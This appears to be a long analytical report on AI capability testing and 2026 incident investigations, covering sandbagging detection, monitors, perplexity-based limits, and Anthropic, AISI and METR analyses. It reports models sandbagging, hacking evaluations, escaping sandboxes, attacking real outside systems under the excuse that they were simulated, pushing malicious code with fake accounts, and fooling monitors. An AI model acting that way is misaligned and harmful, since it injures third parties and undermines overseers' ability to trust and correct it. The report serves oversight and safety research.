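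## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed

DeepMind's safety case depended on the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked certain abilities. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network once has the ability to do so. If a model fails a hundred times, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or it may have failed on purpose.

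Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability would never pass the test. Let e be the probability that the testers' methods are good enough to bring out the ability, and t the probability that the model is trying. If these are independent, a model with the ability fails the test with probability:

1 − e × t

| Methods good enough (e) | Model is trying (t) | Chance that it has the ability after failing |
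|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 2.4% |

Evidence from a model's internals mostly helps testers estimate t, the probability that the model was trying. If the testing methods are mediocre and the model is almost certainly trying, proof that it was trying would reduce the remaining chance that it has crossed the threshold only from 9.7% to 9.1%, while better methods would reduce it to 3.5%. With good methods and an even chance of sandbagging, the same proof would reduce it from 12.1% to 2.4%. Testers should therefore work out how much of their doubt is about whether the model was trying before they examine its internals.

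Evaluators need to check successful runs too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Evaluators can usually detect this just by reading the record of the run.

### From a definition to a decision

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" depend on accurate capability tests. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned that these tests were not on track to support such commitments.

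The developer first has to define the threshold, which means specifying whom the model would help, to do what, and compared with what. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it would meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The year matters because today's tools include other companies' models, so each new model might seem to add almost nothing if today's tools were the baseline. Interpretability can't help with this step because it is a choice about what harm to prevent.

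Nobody can safely test whether novices could make a weapon, so testers use proxy tasks. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the core steps with and without a model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Most tests are cheaper ones, such as written questions about why an experiment failed.

To rule out a dangerous ability, testers want proxy tasks that are easier than the real one, so that any model with the ability would pass. If a model tries and fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, but passing proves little. As models improve and start to pass, developers lose their easiest way of ruling the ability out. Interpretability might show whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out, but writing new questions is usually a simpler way to check.

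The testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They improve the prompts, provide tools, allow repeated attempts and train the model further on similar tasks. They also need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal shows nothing about ability. Elicitation can make a large difference. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that by early 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of a set of software problems and the best agents 87%.

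Outside testers often lack the access or time to draw out a model's full abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about that model, argued that evaluators with shallow access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would later find with more time and better techniques. A contract for an outside capability test should therefore give testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the right to train it. These terms may matter more than access to the model's activations.

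Internal evidence can help with elicitation. For example, if a probe shows that a model represents the right answer while giving a wrong one, the testers have reason to keep trying. But further training often brings out an ability more directly. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring out the ability without the password.

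A model's score on a capability test means little without a comparison. Experts' scores on the same task show how hard it is, and the scores of a control group working without the model show how much the model helps. Examining the model's activations can't provide either comparison, because both depend on how people perform.

Testers also have to allow for improvement after release, when users will find better prompts and tools. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "alert thresholds" designed to give a warning before a model could reach the critical level between rounds of tests. Testers should leave a larger margin for a model with public weights, since the developer can't withdraw it. They can't use interpretability to find out what techniques people will invent later.

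If the result is inconclusive, the decision-maker falls back on the rule's default. The approval formula applies here too, with the burden of unnecessary safeguards in place of the benefit forgone. If that burden is small compared with the harm, the developer should adopt the safeguards even when it considers the ability unlikely.

### Detecting sandbagging

One behavioural test for sandbagging is to change the model's incentive to score well. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems. It got 99% right when it had reason to do well, but 34% when it had read documents indicating that its developers would remove its ability to do arithmetic if it scored high. A gap like this is strong evidence of sandbagging. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the model is trying, because the testers may not have found an incentive that changes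 its behaviour.

Testers can also have another model monitor the chain of thought. Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025) instructed several models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous abilities. When the models did underperform, the monitor caught 64% to 84% of cases. If a monitor with those rates raised no false alarms, finding nothing would multiply the odds of sandbagging by 0.16 to 0.36. That is useful, but a rule that relied on the monitor would also need other evidence.

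Some methods use the weights without interpreting them. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to models' weights. Such changes normally make a model worse, but they sometimes improved the scores of models that were sandbagging. An unexpected improvement is a reason to investigate whether a model is sandbagging.

Probes can look for sandbagging in a model's activations. Apollo Research's probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in tests that included sandbagging, but nobody in that experiment was trying to defeat the probes.

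*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test, organised by AISI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and chose the tasks to defeat the detection methods. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

To win clearly, the blue team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every model that was sandbagging, and no more than 50% for every model that wasn't. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. This is a good standard for a real audit because it penalises misses, false alarms and conclusions that others can't check.

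The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones, even though it could use black-box methods, the models' internals and further training. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but the result is a reason not to assume that detection rates from easier experiments would hold against a determined opponent.

Training was still the most useful method for a capability decision. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance, which better prompts did not do reliably. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Someone judging a threshold needs only the highest score the model can reach, including after training, and not the reason the score rose. The reason matters much more for a safety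 case that argues the model can be trusted, since a model that hides its abilities may hide other things.

Training requires correct demonstrations, or at least a way to check answers automatically. Testers have these for laboratory questions with known answers, but not for designing something no expert has designed before. The case for examining a model's internals is therefore strongest for the most advanced abilities, where testers also have the least experience of whether their tools work.

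Facts about how a model is built can also help rule out an ability. In a risk report covering February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without permission and hide it. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing such an agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The companies told METR enough about their models' architecture to establish that the most capable ones couldn't reason at length without writing their reasoning down, so an AI agent would have had to produce something like those notes.

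METR concluded that the agents could not hide a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation. It said its access allowed it to state this without the caveats of earlier work. The conclusion did not require reading activations. The same argument is weaker for sandbagging, because a model may need little reasoning to get an answer wrong on purpose.

### What the developers' frameworks ask for

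The three developers all specify dangerous abilities in advance, but they differ in what evidence they want.

| Framework | Biology threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, third version (February 2026) | Lower: significant help with known weapons. Higher: significant help with novel ones | Regular risk reports that argue from abilities, threats and safeguards to an overall level of risk |
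| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: help for novices with known threats. Critical: help for experts with highly dangerous novel ones | Automated tests, with "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or human trials where needed, reviewed by an internal advisory group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm | Early-warning tests with an alert threshold, followed by a fuller assessment |

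None of them requires evidence from a model's activations to decide whether the model has crossed a biology threshold. That seems reasonable for a misuse threshold today, because testers can usually train the model to do its best. It would become a gap if models reached abilities that testers could no longer demonstrate or check. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research area but sets no threshold for it.

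The frameworks also leave a lot to the developer's judgement. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in force in 2025, was more specific about how to rule out a capability. It required Anthropic to test versions of the model without safety training, and to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model.

### Three biology decisions and a trial

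In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse and theft because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices with biological weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In one of its trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

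The trial tested only whether the model helped people plan a weapon, so it couldn't show that the model had crossed the threshold. But the result was large enough to make it hard to argue that the model was safe without the safeguards. Anthropic's policy required it to rule the ability out, so the uncertainty was enough to settle the decision. OpenAI decided similarly in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

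In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together resemble part of a virology workflow. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which was not a significant difference.

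The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

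Its results are also less informative about current models, which are much more capable. Trials like this take months, so a developer can't wait for one before every release. They are more useful for checking the quicker tests. If a model greatly improves written plans but hardly improves laboratory work, a developer should give less weight to high scores for plans, at least until models improve enough to change the relationship.

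By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower biology threshold, which concerns known weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

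This doubt seems well founded. A safety margin works if abilities improve gradually from one model to the next, but a sudden jump could cross it between tests. The higher threshold is also harder to test than the lower one. For the lower threshold, testers can easily recruit novices and check results against known procedures. For novel weapons, they would need expert teams as the comparison group and would have no known procedures to check against. Wrongly concluding that the higher threshold has not been crossed could also lead to far more deaths. The tests are therefore weakest for the decision that needs the most certainty, and no existing interpretability tool can make up for this.

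### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each step beyond them. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which requires neither biology tests nor interpretability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

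To calculate perplexity, testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the loss is:

−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

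Pretraining loss largely avoids the problem of elicitation. Pretraining, the first stage of training, directly rewards the model for predicting text, so testers don't need clever prompts to bring out its best performance. The loss is also sensitive to recent progress. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

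In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and welcoming shared measures. But Kaplan pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

Kaplan compared the loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method also used to compare students who took different exams. In its usual form, a model with ability C succeeds on a benchmark of difficulty D with probability:

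1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. It also reports nearly identical losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss can't rule out a dangerous ability.

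Other evidence supports Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in that period came from later training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective if progress came from other sources.

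Companies could also game a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but it would give some correct words a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Comparing companies is also difficult because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

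Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because an incomplete limit would slow development and companies could add to it later. They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. These measures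 cover much of what perplexity misses, but the first two bring back the problems of elicitation and sandbagging.

Perplexity could help developers decide when to test a model's biology capabilities. If a new model's loss falls much more than expected, the developer could repeat its biology tests before using the model internally, without waiting for the next scheduled round. That would address Mowshowitz's concern about sudden jumps, but only for jumps that begin in pretraining. Even if perplexity measured general ability perfectly, it would not settle the biology decision, because nobody knows what perplexity a model needs before it can help design a novel weapon.

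## Investigating an incident

An investigator starts with something the model has already done, while a tester judging a capability threshold wants to know what a model could do. The investigator must answer five questions, roughly in this order.

| Question | Main evidence | Who can usually answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Logs, and the records of those affected | Whoever ran the system |
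| What allowed it? | Configuration, instructions, permissions, and the safeguards in force | Whoever ran the system |
| Why did the model act as it did? | Chain of thought, follow-up questions, resampling, activations | Anyone who can rerun the model, though usually only the developer can read activations |
| Where did the tendency come from? | Training data, rewards, and versions saved during training | The developer |
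| Will it happen again? | Replications in many similar situations | Anyone who can rerun the model in a realistic simulation |

Investigators can find out what happened and what allowed it without knowing anything about the model's internals. Internal evidence mainly helps explain why the model acted as it did, and in the incidents of 2026 it contributed less than rerunning the models did.

### Stopping the harm and warning those affected

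Stopping a model doesn't require knowing why it acted as it did. BTW Media reports that Anthropic halted the affected cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 and notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and three affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic published its full analysis of the causes on 9 September.

UK AISI worked in the same order after a model attacked outsiders during one of its tests that July. Before publishing its incident report on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, the software platform the model had used, and worked with it to remove what the model had left there. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

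UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how the institute designs its tests. The institute could resume most of its testing by 1 October, three weeks before it published its findings on why the model had attacked.

A credible sign of harm is enough evidence to justify containment, because a needless pause does little harm and the operator can reverse it. The operator needs somebody with the authority to switch the model off, and a record of which outside systems the model reached in order to know whom to warn.

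### What happened

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, all in exercises built by the same partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error left a connection open, and each model attacked real systems belonging to outsiders. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. The other three involved Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6, and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

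Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 records of test runs. The agent found three incidents but missed a group of records from runs that also had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four known incidents is only a weak check on the search, because a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

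Investigators must also check that the records are genuine. In August, METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents meant to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and that 700 took part in the attack. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An investigator should compare a model's transcript with records the model could not have written, such as network logs or the victim's own data.

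Even an investigator with genuine records can get details wrong at first. Anthropic corrected two details the day after publishing its assessment. The repository had removed the malicious package in less than an hour, rather than about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, rather than several.

### What allowed it

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. BTW Media attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

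Other conditions made an attack more likely. None of the instructions listed which systems were in scope, and some of the exercises had become impossible to complete. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times.

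Investigators can use resampling to test a condition like this, as well as a model's reasons. Anthropic reran the research model from two points in its record, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time when the rerun began where the target went down. It gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time when the rerun began later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real. Telling the model early enough that it could stop without penalty would probably have prevented this attack.

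Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it examined in depth. Its cyber classifiers, which block offensive hacking, would have stopped all three, but Anthropic runs such exercises without them because they would flag so much of the work. The filter that reviews an agent's actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

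A third safeguard, a monitor that reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. In METR's exercise at Anthropic, by contrast, access to the attacker's notes would have made the monitors much better. Seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor if the reasoning reveals a plan, but can mislead the monitor if it contains a plausible excuse, so it makes sense to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

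### Why the model acted as it did

In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic accepted Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in its September assessment.

The two readings call for different remedies. If Mythos 5 was mistaken about where it was, better isolation and clearer instructions might be enough. If it would have carried on even if it had known, Anthropic also has to change the model.

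Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could tell if the output from the incident came from a real or a simulated system. It showed each piece of output, without the surrounding record, to separate instances of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It described the output as simulated in 72% of actions and didn't address the question in 27%.

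This comparison probably overstates the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it. They also hadn't read the instructions, which said there was no internet access and so gave the original model a reason to doubt signs of the real internet. But three cases in almost 1,900 actions is very few, especially as some of those actions, such as looking for money to pay for a phone number, didn't obviously belong in an exercise.

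Anthropic also stopped the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The share was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package. During this time, the model was gathering more evidence that the internet was real, so the evidence doesn't explain the drop.

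When the model's answer acknowledged some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it changed its answer to state that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Follow-up questions can show that a model's account is inconsistent, but not whether the belief it describes caused its actions. Resampling tests that more directly. In the PyPI case, if Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Adding signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote about its target, but did not clearly change how often it acted outside its sandbox.

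However, the signs may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed. When Anthropic asked about real-world impact after the same kind of edit, the share of answers acknowledging it rose only from 10% to 17%, which is within the margin of error. The unambiguous line about the live host always stopped the original upload, though in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead. The model's view of its situation therefore affected its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

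The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. Anthropic inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task, at different distances from a harmful action. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the record, 55% when one turn followed it, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue contributed to the biased reading of the evidence. The result is a reason to repeat important limits during long agent tasks instead of stating them once at the start.

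The same method gave a different answer for Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on. Anthropic made four versions of its record:

| Edit to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
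| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Information about permission changed the model's behaviour substantially, but more proof that the company was real did not. After the notice, most of the remaining activity was read-only. The model had apparently assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Clearer rules about authorisation would therefore be a promising remedy for Opus 4.7, though a less reliable one for Mythos 5.

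Resampling can also show that a reassuring event was partly luck. The research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the record from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. If every further stretch of ten actions offered another independent chance of 5.5%, the model would stop within 100 actions with a probability of:

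1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Interpretability tools gave weak evidence that the models' statements didn't fully match their internal states. Natural language autoencoders gave signals of a real environment for 19% of the relevant actions, and the template lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" slightly more often where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text). The autoencoders also described the model as rationalising in 4% of 2,430 answers that denied any harm. But the model was arguing for continuing in those answers, so "building a justification" may simply have described the text.

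The autoencoders showed signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable sign of this in answers where the model stopped. But for this question, the model stopped in only 15 answers, and a signal that appears in 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

Anthropic considered the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and trusted it less than the reasoning text. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Most of this conclusion would hold without the interpretability results, but it would be much weaker without the resampling, because the July interpretation was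 also based on an analysis of what the model had written.

### Where the tendency came from

Usually, only the developer can investigate training. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in the reinforcement learning of five models and found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes. In one common form, the model noticed that it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for it. The rates probably would have risen during training if it had consistently rewarded such reasoning, but they did not.

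The excuse that Mythos 5 used in the incident, that the setting was simulated, was much rarer. The model used it to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Most of these episodes were computer tasks in which a flaw had removed the intended solution. The model was right that these settings were simulated. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many training environments are simulations.

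Anthropic also found that its decision to remove some training tasks had probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

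A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more tasks of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Both models started from the same version, so comparing them gives much better evidence about training than comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

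Several older models scored worse on average than Mythos 5 on the same test, but Mythos 5 behaved worst in most of Anthropic's recreations of the incidents, so the test must miss part of what went wrong. Anthropic found no single root cause and does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

### Whether it will happen again

To test whether the behaviour would recur, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In a separate set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

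These figures are not estimates of how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. That depends on two quantities:

chance of harm = (chance that such a situation arises) × (chance of harm in that situation)

Anthropic measured only the second, and that figure is probably too high because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often a deployed agent faces an impossible task with unclear limits.

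A replication is also hard to interpret when the model's excuse is true. In all the runs with severe harm, the model had said that the environment or the people in it were fake, which is correct in a simulation. A model that attacks only fake targets would be harmless, but these incidents showed that a model can call a real target fake.

Replaying the original records with newer models avoids some of this difficulty, since the evidence in those records came from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 always declined to continue, but on the research model's record it almost never declined. Replaying only one of these records would have given a misleading idea of how Opus 5 behaves.

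### Two reports on the same attack

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July attack in AISI's tests. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

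AISI and Anthropic shared their findings while they worked. A few researchers at each could read the full records, and a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI also had the full chain of thought of every model it tested, but lacked information about training. It concentrated on the most serious run and then built a much larger simulated test. Anthropic examined the main run in depth and also looked at the other eight.

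*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. When the record of a task grows longer than a model can handle, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The original summary used words such as "persona" for real people. The researchers replaced these with neutral words, then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer.

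After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm.

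The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An evidence standard based on comparing a model's words with its actions should therefore require several versions of the question.

AISI's results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the original upload. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, while AISI put its statements in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's experiments show that a reminder becomes less effective after a few turns. The tasks and the length of the reruns also differed.

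Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. All the arguments favoured continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

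This is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't show what the model believed. Someone who sincerely holds a false belief may also defend it with bad arguments that all favor the same conclusion.

The two reports agree, which is reassuring, though less so than if the investigations had been fully independent. Both relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and on AI graders. AISI used Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify the results, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected both investigations.

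For the larger test, AISI ran 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It found far lower rates than Anthropic did for every Claude model except Mythos 5.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

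One reason is that Anthropic counted more kinds of behaviour, such as faking an identity, which Opus 4.8 did in 27% of AISI's runs. Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both tests, but a regulator couldn't use either test's rate without knowing exactly what the testers counted.

AISI also looked at why models held back. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. The outcomes were nearly the same, but Opus 5's reasons are more reassuring because a more capable model might overcome the practical obstacles.

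The reports differ on why Anthropic's newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic had suggested in September that better training was responsible, and the experiment with the two versions of Mythos 5 supports this. AISI does not rule it out, but found that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

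AISI's caution seems justified. Anthropic measured the effect of its training in simulations too, so the training might have taught the model to recognise such simulations as well as to behave better. An investigator could separate these two effects by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and repeating the exercise, as Anthropic has done with other models before release. An outside investigator would need white-box access for this, which the rest of AISI's investigation did not require.

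### Who investigates

METR has agreed to investigate both sets of incidents independently. Anthropic says its agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published either investigation.

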